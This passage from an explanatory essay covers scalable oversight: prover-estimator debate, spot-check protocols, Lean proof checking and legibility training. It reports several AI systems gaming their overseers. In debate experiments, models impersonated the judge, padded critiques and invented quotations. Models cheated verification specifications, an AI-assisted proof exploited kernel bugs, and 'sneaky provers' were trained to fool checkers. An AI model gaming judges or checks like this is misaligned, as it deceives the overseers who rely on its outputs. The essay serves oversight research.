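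In ordinary debate, the critic loses if neither side can find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, the prover has to find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities, so a prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't benefit from it.

In symbols, the prover's reward in round k is

a × (M − p) / ρ^k,

where a is +1 for a bet that the estimator was too low, −1 for too high and 0 for about right. p is the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim. M is 1 or 0, depending on whether the claim comes out true when you draw answers to the subclaims from the estimator's new probabilities. In the last round, the human judgment takes the place of M. The number ρ (rho) measures how delicate an argument may be. The estimator receives the negative of the reward.

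The rounds count down from k = d to k = 0, so with ρ above 1, later bets are worth more. This protects an honest prover, because a dishonest estimator must eventually contradict itself or the judge, and the prover then gains more than it lost on earlier bets. The prover also receives 1/ρ^(d+1) at the start if its answer matches one drawn from the estimator's first probability.

The main theorem has two parts. *Soundness* means that a prover can't profit from wrong answers. For every strategy that the prover might use, there is an estimator that keeps its average total reward at or below

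P(the prover's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η.

You can make η as small as you like by giving the estimator more computing power, and the power needed grows as 1/η². *Completeness* means that honesty is rewarded. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable (the next part explains stability), it earns on average at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on each question, however powerful the estimator is. The theorem allows for a small share of questions where these conditions fail.

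The differences in reward are small. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/256 (about 0.0039), while one that is right 90% of the time earns at most about 0.0035 plus η. Training would have to detect this difference in the random outcomes of many debates.

The computing power the estimator needs also grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the method suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

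The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but doesn't provide a way to train one. It starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers, and adjusts it whenever the prover could tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth. The number of adjustments is limited, so the final estimator isn't too large. But each adjustment requires the correct answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator nearly as good.

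### Stable arguments

An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't change its conclusion very often. More exactly, suppose the subclaims have true answers z, and you replace these with random answers z′. You may link the errors in any way you like, but each answer, taken alone, can be wrong with probability at most ε. Let M(z) be the conclusion that follows from the answers z. The argument is ρ-stable at this step if, for every ε greater than zero,

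P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρ × ε.

Suppose the claim is that most of 60 published studies support a drug, and 40 of them do. To overturn it, at least ten of those 40 studies have to be wrong. If you pick ten at random to be wrong, each supporting study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is at least 4. No other choice of errors gives a higher value, so ρ is exactly 4.

Suppose a proof has 100 steps that all have to be right, and one step, chosen at random, is wrong. Each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the proof always fails. Here ρ is 100. An obfuscated argument looks convincing for the same reason, since any given step is very likely to be right.

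The definition in the first version of the paper used conditional probabilities, meaning how likely a subclaim is given the answers to others, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed the error. The corrected definition uses only the probability that each subclaim is wrong on its own.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume stability to prove completeness, but not to prove soundness. A dishonest prover therefore gains nothing from an unstable argument, but an honest one may lose with an argument that is true. This can happen even when both models have the correct answer, because the protocol can't distinguish a correct unstable argument from an obfuscated one. The rejected arguments include long chains in which every step is essential, as in many mathematical proofs, and close calls, such as a claim supported by 50 of 99 studies. The honest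 prover needs only one stable argument for its claim, but it may not be able to find one.

Setting ρ high enough to accept the 100-step proof would remove most of the benefit of debate. The protocol needs on the order of ρ^d debates to give a useful training signal, while the full argument has q^d claims at its lowest level. When every step is essential, ρ equals q, and debate saves no work over checking every claim.

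*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover lists its subclaims and says which are true. If the conclusion depends too delicately on those answers, the critic can show this and win immediately. Otherwise, the critic chooses a subclaim at random, with probabilities it works out from the argument's structure, and the debate continues from there.

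In the drug example, a prover that falsely claims 40 supporting studies must be lying about at least ten of them, so checking one at random catches a lie at least a quarter of the time. Over d rounds, the chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that minimum is about one in a thousand, so roughly 3,000 debates give a 95% chance of catching the false answer at least once. If each claim rests on 99 others, the full argument has about 9.5 billion claims at its lowest level.

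This guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. The critic also doesn't need a complicated response to the prover's particular strategy, which should make training easier. Li and colleagues consider the ban on delicate arguments natural where human judgment is fuzzy, since one slightly wrong judgment could change the result.

They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking questions, because any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d questions to find a flaw reliably. This makes Barnes and Christiano's conclusion more precise. Someone may still find a way around the limit, for example by using known structure in how people judge or by exploiting the prover's limited computing power. Without such an addition, better rules won't allow true but delicate arguments to succeed.

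These guarantees also depend on the judge deciding the final claims correctly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) showed that a few mistaken judgments can cause a large error in what a model learns.

### Experiments with AI models

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most informative recent experiment, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the debate version, one model learned both to write solutions and to criticise them. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and each side's reward was its share of the votes.

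Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. Its accuracy improved early and then fell, while its reward kept rising. Partway through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy rose and mostly stayed up, peaking at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between the other two figures.

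The gain in peak accuracy is modest. It matters more that accuracy didn't collapse, because developers who don't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. When its critiques had no length limit, it soon won almost every debate, apparently because the judge favoured longer text. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which may also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the prover reply made the judge more reliable, though the prover also began using capital letters and accusations. Kenton and colleagues mention a similar experiment by another group in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly fooled the judge.

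Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title, are not very worried about a dishonest critic, because developers would discard it after training and keep only the model's first answer. They worry more that limiting the critic could let subtle flaws through. They also warn that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try to win, so it could fail with models already willing to cooperate against the judge.

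A critic can also know the truth and still not help for a different reason. In another of the experiments, Kenton and colleagues trained a model on correct answers to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. But it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. A better judge might solve this problem, but it wouldn't help a critic locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

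How much debate helps also depends on the judge's ability. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues its case without an opponent. In tests on code, logic and mathematics, debate helped only when the judge was capable enough.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested prover-estimator debate by training small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, on questions about long passages. The estimator's probabilities didn't improve consistently, and with the smallest model the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's reward stayed near or below zero, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

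Guan and Hou attribute their results to a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what models learn through training, but say the results don't refute the protocol. The smallest prover barely changed during training, so it never learned to play the game well enough to test the protocol. Still, the theorem guarantees only that a good estimator exists, and this experiment shows how hard it can be to train one.

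None of these experiments measured obfuscated arguments. The mathematics solutions were probably short enough for a critic to check in full, and Guan and Hou kept their debates shallow to save computing power. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to measure how often models trained by debate produce arguments whose flaw neither side can find. Guan and Hou suggest building tests with deep arguments and deliberately hidden flaws, but only after someone gets the basic training to work.

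## Outputs that a few hidden errors cannot overturn

In the 10,000-step derivation, one wrong step could spoil the result, so you had to read 9,500 steps for a 95% chance of finding it. Suppose instead that the result is wrong only when at least 5% of the steps are wrong. A policy then needs at least 500 wrong steps to reach a false result. If you read 60 steps at random, the chance of missing every wrong one is at most 0.95^60, or about 5%. At six minutes per step, this takes six hours rather than 950.

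The length of the derivation no longer matters much. If it had ten million steps, 60 checks would still be enough, because at least 500,000 of those steps would be wrong.

A computation is *ε-robust* if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the answers it relies on are wrong. In the derivation, each answer is a judgment about whether a step follows from earlier ones. Catching a false result with 95% probability takes about 3/ε random checks, which is 60 for an ε of 5% and 300 for 1%. If a single wrong answer can change the result of a 10,000-step derivation, the formula gives more checks than there are steps, and you would have to check nearly all of them. Prover-estimator debate requires a similar property, stability, which is defined in terms of probabilities rather than the number of wrong answers.

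Wrong answers are harder to count when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose an AI system diagnoses a patient by asking a doctor a series of questions, and it misreports the first answer. Its later questions are then all about the wrong disease, though the doctor answers each of them correctly. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) counts this as one wrong answer, however far off the diagnosis ends up, so a robust computation has to recover from an early mistake like this.

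### Interactive proofs and oracles

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a much weaker *verifier* and tries to convince it of a claim. The method must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with a small probability. For AI oversight, the prover would be the policy, and the verifier would be a rater or a simple program run on a rater's behalf.

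Suppose you are colour-blind and somebody claims that two balls, which look identical to you, have different colours. You hold the balls behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them again and ask whether you swapped them. Someone who sees a difference will always answer correctly. If the balls are the same colour, the other person can only guess, and if you repeat this 20 times, the chance of guessing right every time is about one in a million. You can check the claim without seeing the difference yourself because the other person doesn't know how your coin landed.

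Adi Shamir proved that a verifier limited to polynomial time can check any problem in PSPACE with a single prover. His method needs a full mathematical description of the computation, which nobody has for human judgment. Debate uses two provers to reach the same class, but it does not need that description.

Computer scientists represent human judgment as an *oracle*, something that answers questions without revealing how it works. A database or a laboratory experiment can also be an oracle. The classical protocols turn a computation into equations and then test the equations at points that don't correspond to any real question. With a human oracle, this would be a bit like asking a lawyer to assess clause 12.5 of a contract that has nothing between clauses 12 and 13.

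A result *relativizes* if it holds for every oracle. Chen and colleagues cite the view of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute that any interactive proof meant for AI safety must relativize. Researchers turned to debate largely because it relativizes, while Shamir's theorem doesn't.

### When the result depends on every answer

For computations that depend on every answer, no single-prover method can save the verifier much work. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved this for an oracle with random answers. The idea of the proof is roughly this:

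1. Take a computation that asks 10,000 questions, where changing any one answer changes the result. Suppose that the claimed result is true.
2. Now imagine a second world in which one answer, chosen at random, is different. The claimed result is false there.
3. In the second world, a dishonest prover pretends that this answer never changed. It then sends exactly the messages that an honest prover would send in the first world.
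4. A verifier who asks the oracle 100 questions has only about a 1% chance of asking the one that differs. Otherwise, the two worlds look the same, so a verifier who accepts the true claim also accepts the false one.

The calculation is the same as for a single hidden flaw, but the theorem also rules out cleverer methods. Further conversation with the prover doesn't help, nor does assuming that the prover has limited computing power.

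The theorem leaves some hope because human judgments aren't random. If you know what a lawyer thought of 50 similar clauses, you can probably guess what they will think of the next one, and a protocol might exploit this regularity. Chen and colleagues do so for oracles whose answers all lie on a *low-degree polynomial*, a fairly simple curve or its equivalent in more dimensions. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if a prover gives you the wrong line, almost any point you test will reveal the error. Low-degree polynomials behave similarly, and their protocol needs to ask the oracle only one question, even if the computation isn't robust. But the verifier must be able to ask about the points in between, so the method doesn't yet work for people.

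### One prover without an opponent

Chen and colleagues also give protocols for robust computations and any oracle. They want to avoid some of debate's assumptions, namely that two models are equally capable, that they really compete, and that one of them is truthful. Their simplest protocol has three steps:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the prover can't find a second list with the same fingerprint.
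2. Using a cryptographic protocol from 1992, the prover shows that it knows a list with this fingerprint and that the answers on it lead to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier asks the oracle the same questions and compares the answers.

Suppose ε is 5%, so the verifier asks 40 questions. If the claimed result is false, more than 5% of the answers on the list must be wrong, and 40 random checks miss all of them at most about 13% of the time. Running the protocol three times reduces this to about 0.2%.

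The second step covers everything a machine can check, such as whether the prover combined the answers correctly. The cryptographic method encodes the calculation so that any mistake shows up in many places, which means even one mistake gets the prover caught. The verifier cannot encode a person's judgment this way, so only the oracle's answers need to be robust.

The prover also has to fix its list before it learns which entries the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could answer those 40 questions truthfully and lie about the rest. In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) studied proofs that the prover sends in a single message. They proved that robustness isn't enough if the verifier's checks are determined by a short piece of public information and cover only a small part of the answers. This holds even when the computation only takes the majority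 of many yes-or-no answers. Their method uses a secret key to hide which answers the verifier will check.

A more practical difficulty is that these protocols assume an oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and people do not always do so. Suppose a model predicts a rater's answers honestly but gets 1% of them wrong. A verifier that checks 60 answers and rejects on any mismatch would reject a correct result about 45% of the time. The verifier could allow a few mismatches if it checked more answers. With 200 checks and up to five mismatches allowed, it would reject this honest model about 2% of the time and accept a list with 5% wrong answers about 6% of the time.

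### Returning the model to an earlier state

A developer who runs a model can save its state and restore it later. Guan and colleagues use this to replace the fingerprint. Once the model has worked out its list of answers, the verifier saves the model's state, asks about entry 4,000, then restores the saved state and asks about entry 7,312. The second answer can't depend on the first question, because the restored model never received it. So the model can do no better than if it had written down the whole list before the verifier chose any questions.

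This version needs no cryptographic assumptions and works even against a prover with unlimited computing power. After the verifier processes a description of the computation once, its work on each new case depends mainly on 1/ε and the length of the input and output, rather than on the size of the computation.

The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't also restore. An AI agent with access to files, the internet or other models could save a note about the first question. The developer would have to cut off this access during the check, which seems feasible for a model that answers questions but awkward for one whose task requires those tools.

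Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on pictures of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that sees only six pixels of a picture and guesses the digit, and it is right for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The computation showed it many random views of one picture and asked each time whether the digit was, say, a 5. The result was yes if more than half of the answers were yes. The researchers varied the number of views from 256 (2^8) to about 67 million (2^26), with these median results:

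| Views | Oracle queries by the verifier | Verifier's time relative to direct evaluation | Prover's time relative to direct evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^8 | 76 | 6,976 times | 4,809 times |
| 2^16 | 76 | 46 times | 117 times |
| 2^22 | 76 | 1.17 times | 61 times |
| 2^24 | 78 | 0.39 times | 59 times |
| 2^26 | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The number of queries barely changed because ε stayed at about 0.31, and 0.69^76 is already less than one in a trillion. Checking became faster than direct evaluation at about seven million views. This comparison favors direct evaluation, which only looked up stored answers, at well under a billionth of a second each. If every answer required a person or a large model, checking would be faster with far fewer views.

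The experiment shows that the protocol runs and what resources it uses, but the task didn't need it. Guan and colleagues point out that a verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. The protocol becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers or when the computation processes the answers further. They also selected 50 pictures for which the smallest computation was robust, with an ε of at least 1/8. An ε of 0.31 means that at least about 81% of the views gave the right digit, so these were fairly clear cases. They didn't count the work of saving and restoring the model, although each restore of a real model means copying its state.

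### Surveys, contracts and programs

Chen and colleagues do not settle which realistic oversight tasks are robust, but surveys often are. Suppose 10,000 people answered a yes-or-no question and 6,000 said yes. To report that most people said no, a prover would have to misreport more than 1,000 answers, and you would have a 95% chance of finding a false one by contacting about 30 respondents at random. If only 5,010 had said yes, 11 false answers would be enough, and you would have to contact about 2,400 people for the same chance of finding one.

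A single false entry may be enough to distort an average. In a survey of 10,000 people's incomes, one invented income of $1 billion raises the average by about $100,000 but hardly moves the median. The choice of statistic can therefore determine whether spot checks work.

Contracts are harder. Chen and colleagues introduce their method with a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right, which is about the least robust kind of task. Suppose one of a contract's 400 clauses lets the other party cancel at any time and keep your deposit. A prover can hide that clause with one false answer, and you would have to read 380 clauses for a 95% chance of finding it.

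Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption because people make mistakes, so a result that changes with a few of their answers isn't very meaningful. This is a good argument about surveys. But one bad clause in a contract can cost you the deposit however unreliable the readers are, so it still matters whether the contract contains one.

A program with one security hole poses the same problem, and sometimes a worse one, because the hole may come from combining two functions that are each safe on their own. A person who judges the functions one at a time could then answer every question correctly, and the program would still be insecure. These protocols check only that the model followed an agreed procedure and reported the oracle's answers accurately, so the verifier must already have a good procedure. Chen and colleagues list tasks for which the verifier has no such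 procedure as an open problem.

You could instead accept a low rate of flawed programs. If you thoroughly check 60 programs chosen at random and find no flaws, you can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the programs are flawed. But according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a developer would also have to defend the claim that the system can't cause unacceptable outcomes at the given error rate. That may be easy for summaries of news articles, but it is hard for code that protects a bank, because one security hole may be enough to cause such an outcome.

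### What redundancy can fix

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, such as by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well against independent mistakes. If five readers each misjudge a clause 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.9% of the time.

Having five readers per clause instead of one doesn't make the contract more robust against a dishonest prover. With one reader, the prover has to misreport one answer out of 400, or 0.25%. With five, it has to misreport three out of 2,000, or 0.15%. You would then have to check about 1,260 answers for a 95% chance of catching it, up from 380.

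Adding more readers can't solve this as long as each answer concerns only one clause. The result can be 5%-robust only if each clause that could ruin the contract gets more than 5% of all the answers. At most 19 clauses can each get that many, and this contract has 400. Having 20 lawyers each read the entire contract and then vote might be robust, but it would lose the savings that spot checks were supposed to provide.

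Adding readers can also make things worse if the clause is worded to mislead people. If 80% of readers would miss the problem, one reader catches it 20% of the time, while a majority of five catches it only about 6% of the time. If a single objection is enough to reject the contract, five readers catch it about 67% of the time, but you also reject more good contracts. These figures assume the readers judge independently, but copies of one AI model may all miss the same thing.

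None of the protocols can correct a mistake in the oracle's own answers, because they check the prover's answers against the oracle's. If the oracle is human judgment and people would approve a flawed clause, the prover can truthfully report that they approve it. Robustness doesn't help here, because it protects against a prover that misreports human judgment.

### Signed answers

When a result depends on every answer, whoever provides the answers can also sign them digitally. A prover would then have to forge a signature to change even one answer. Goldwasser and Kalai showed that this removes the need for robustness, and the verifier doesn't have to ask the oracle anything. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) independently studies signed answers as a way to check results based on confidential data. In its examples, a physician signs judgments about an employee's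 medical records, and a laboratory signs its test results. The verifier has to trust these signers to sign only genuine answers and keep their signing keys private.

Having the oracle sign its answers suits databases and laboratories, which can sign answers as they produce them. It saves much less work when the oracle is a person, because people must give and sign every answer the computation uses. If a derivation relies on 10,000 human judgments, the verifier has little to do, but people still have to make all 10,000. If the computation is robust, so that a few wrong judgments cannot overturn its result, the model could predict the judgments and people would only need to confirm a sample.

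## Machine-checked proofs and answers trained to be easy to check

Spot checks fail when one wrong step can spoil a result, but a computer can check every step if someone writes the steps in a form it can read. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write such proofs.

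### How a proof checker works

Go back to the dinner party with six rules, for which no guest list works. A formal proof of this might begin:

1. If Ben comes, Cleo comes (rule 3). Ben and Cleo don't both come (rule 6). So Ben doesn't come.
2. If Ana comes, Ben comes (rule 2). Ben doesn't come (line 1). So Ana doesn't come.

Each line follows from the rules and earlier lines by a fixed pattern. Line 2 uses the pattern "if P then Q; not Q; so not P". A checker has a short list of these patterns and tests whether every line fits one. If line 2 cited rule 3 by mistake, the pattern wouldn't fit and the checker would reject the proof. The checker needs no information about dinners, or about who wrote the proof and why.

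In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* runs these tests. Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. A person, a search program or an AI model can look for the proof, and none has to be reliable, because the kernel rejects bad proofs.

The 10,000-step derivation with one planted error took 950 hours to search by hand. If it were a formal proof and the kernel tested a thousand steps per second, the kernel would reach the wrong step within ten seconds. The hour the producer spent making that step look right would not have helped hide it. A producer can still pad a proof to make it slow to check, but you can see how long the check is taking and stop it.

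Obfuscated arguments also fail against a proof checker. In the RSA-2048 example, Lean would require proofs of both of the prover's claims, and the false one can't be proved. The honest side only has to supply the primality test and the proof that it works.

### Two very long proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number larger than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and several mathematicians checked it. After two months, one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap, which Wiles spent a year repairing. The corrected proof was published in 1995 and was 129 pages long.

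In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a version of this proof in Lean in 11 days. The Lean version has about 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says that people sometimes suggested priorities, but wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the one-line statement of the theorem.

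Anthropic then rebuilt the whole proof as a single project. The build fails if the proof has any gap or uses any axiom beyond the three that Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, relies on. A tool called comparator confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a reference file, and nanoda, an independently written kernel, also accepted the proof. A full build takes just under six hours on 96 processor cores. A person spending ten seconds on each line would need about 36,000 hours, or 18 working years.

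Nobody has to read those lines to trust the result, because the build derives Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and an odd definition partway through the proof can't weaken that conclusion. But the agents wrote many definitions of their own, and some are narrower than their names suggest. What the project calls Ribet's theorem, for example, covers only the cases this proof needs. Anyone who wants to use that result elsewhere does have to read its definition, and the project's documentation warns against citing it as the general theorem.

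This is about the best case for an optimist, at least if the only question is whether the theorem is true. But Mathlib's maintainers also want general, readable code that a person has reviewed, and the proof can't go into the library as it stands. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Mathlib already had around 3,000 proposed changes open.

Readers need more background to understand the classification of finite simple groups. A group is roughly a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, and the classification lists all the finite simple groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents that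 wrote a proof of about 43 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were small, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and proved it by a different route. All of these errors were presumably honest mistakes, in work that experts had every reason to read closely, but a planted error would have faced the same machine check.

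But here the statement takes work to read. The list contains 18 infinite families and 26 exceptional groups, the largest of which has about 8 × 10^53 elements. If the definition of one family were accidentally broad enough to include every simple group, the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would still accept it. Someone who knows group theory has to check the definitions.

### What people still have to check

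The kernel establishes that a statement follows from the axioms, but people have to decide whether it is the statement they wanted. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones.

For those, it recommends a tool called comparator. Someone you trust first writes a file containing the statement without a proof. Comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment so that its code can't tamper with your computer. It then checks that the statement and every definition it uses match the trusted file exactly, so a producer can't quietly prove something easier. In the strictest mode, it also checks that several independent kernels accept the proof. These checks don't catch errors in the trusted file itself.

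*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) includes a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture. The conjecture says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. The misleading version in effect requires only that p + q − n be 0, instead of requiring that p + q equal n. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 work for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true. In a test of 999,998 even numbers, the pair had the correct sum for only one, the number 6.

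This counts as a hidden flaw because a reader who doesn't know how Lean subtracts could read the line several times and miss it. But the reader knows which line to study and can test the claim with examples, such as n = 20, which exposes the trick.

A sound Lean proof can also accompany a written proof that is wrong. AI systems often translate written arguments into Lean, and a translation counts as a success once Lean accepts it, so the model may change the argument so that Lean accepts it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. It also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. The mismatch doesn't matter if you only want to know whether the theorem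 holds, provided that the formal statement is right, but it matters a lot if you want to learn from the written argument or build on it.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three papers, none with Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error. But according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, AI-written code is good evidence that a proof is correct only after certain tests, and in many cases, including this release, nobody has run them systematically.

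The kernel can be wrong too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains that the proof exploited unrelated bugs in the two kernels. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that a malicious program could have used the kernel bug to prove any theorem, even under comparator.

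De Moura still thinks a second kernel is worth having, because the false proof needed a separate bug in each. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is sceptical and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura seems to have the better argument here, since nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug and an up-to-date copy would apparently have rejected the proof. Even so, the episode is a good reason not to multiply two kernels' error rates. If each wrongly accepted one false proof in a thousand, independently, both would accept one in a million. But training that rewards a model for passing both would push it towards the proofs that fool both.

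However, a bug in a kernel is easier to fix than a flaw in a person's judgment. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after someone reported a short version of the false proof, and anyone can recheck old proofs with the fixed kernel.

A proof could exploit this bug only through code that manipulates Lean itself, which ordinary definitions and proofs don't do. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, looked for such code in Anthropic's proof. The Next Web reports that an agent flagged every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. Buzzard read the roughly 100 flagged lines, which only defined a convenience for writing proofs.

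### Specifications for programs

A *specification* is an exact statement of what an output must satisfy. A machine can check a proof that a program meets its specification on every input, including inputs that no tester would think of. Such a check would have caught the flaw in the leap-year program if the specification had covered century years.

But models can pass such a check without doing the task. In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to write 77 textbook algorithms with proofs of correctness. Experts wrote the specifications, and a language model judged whether the programs that passed the checker also matched the task description. A fair number didn't. In Dafny, one of the three languages tested, Gemini 3 Flash passed the checker on about 56% of tasks, but it passed the checker and was also judged to match the description on only 40%. The models are no longer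 current, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than the rates themselves.

Some of the solutions relied on cheats, such as assuming a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. A stricter set-up can stop that, as comparator does by rejecting extra axioms. Other solutions implemented a simpler algorithm than the one in the task. No kernel can detect this, because the program meets the specification. For example, a slow sorting program and a fast one both meet the specification "the output is in order and contains the same items as the input".

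John Wentworth's more basic objection is that expressing what you want in a formal language can take as much work as writing the program, or more, and that often you don't understand what you want well enough to try. The specification for the leap-year program, for example, is practically the program, and a rater who has forgotten the century rule will leave it out of both.

The work of writing a specification varies greatly with the task. The specification for sorting has two clauses, however long or complicated the program is, and the goal for the Fermat proof took one line. When a faster program replaces an old one, the old program can serve as the specification. A partial specification can also be useful. For example, a proof that a program never reads outside its own memory rules out a whole class of security holes, without anyone having to define everything else the program should do.

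AI models can also write specifications, but then the specifications can be flawed too. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *VeriScale* that about 69% of GPT-5.5's specifications passed an existing set of tests. They then had a model write wrong programs designed to slip past flawed specifications, and used the programs' outputs as further tests. Only 44% passed the larger set, so about a third of the specifications that had passed the original tests were wrong. Building the larger set cost less than $60 in model use, which is encouraging because it means these flaws were cheap to find once someone searched for them. But the method needs a correct reference program for each task, which new software doesn't have.

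Wentworth also expects that anyone good at software security would distrust the assumptions behind a formal proof. A proof about a Lean program, for example, assumes that Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the program runs on, works correctly. In 2026, automated testing of a ZIP program written in Lean gave some reason for distrust by uncovering a memory bug in the runtime that a crafted 156-byte file could trigger.

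### Training a model to write answers that are easy to check

Most answers will never come with a formal proof. A developer can instead train the policy to write answers that a weaker checker can follow. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). Training goes in rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct, using problems with known answers.
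2. A much larger model, the helpful prover, earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. A sneaky prover earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. The verifier trains again on solutions that include the new ones, and the next round starts.

The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds. People who had little time to judge each solution also became more accurate on the helpful prover's work, although the prover was not trained on their judgments. The same qualities that made a solution easy for a small model to check apparently made it easier for people to check too.

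People became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The verifier could learn from each new batch of tricks, but the people had no such training. So the game helps a rater when the policy is trained to be clear, but it also shows how to build a policy that misleads the same rater. A developer who uses only the helpful prover gets the benefit, but has to be confident that its training actually rewarded correct solutions.

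Kirchner and colleagues also found that training for clear answers limited accuracy, a tradeoff they call a legibility tax. A model trained only to get the right answer gained the most accuracy, but its solutions became harder to follow, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. Training with the verifier kept solutions readable but produced only about half the gain in accuracy. A developer in a competitive market might not accept the smaller gain.

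Letting one model solve the problem and training a second to rewrite the solution for the checker might avoid the tax. The risk is that the version that passes isn't the argument the first model relied on, a problem Bastounis and colleagues found in translations into Lean. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem, since the rewritten solution can stand by itself. But if an engineer asks why a model chose one design over another, a tidy reason that played no part in the choice could be worse than no explanation.

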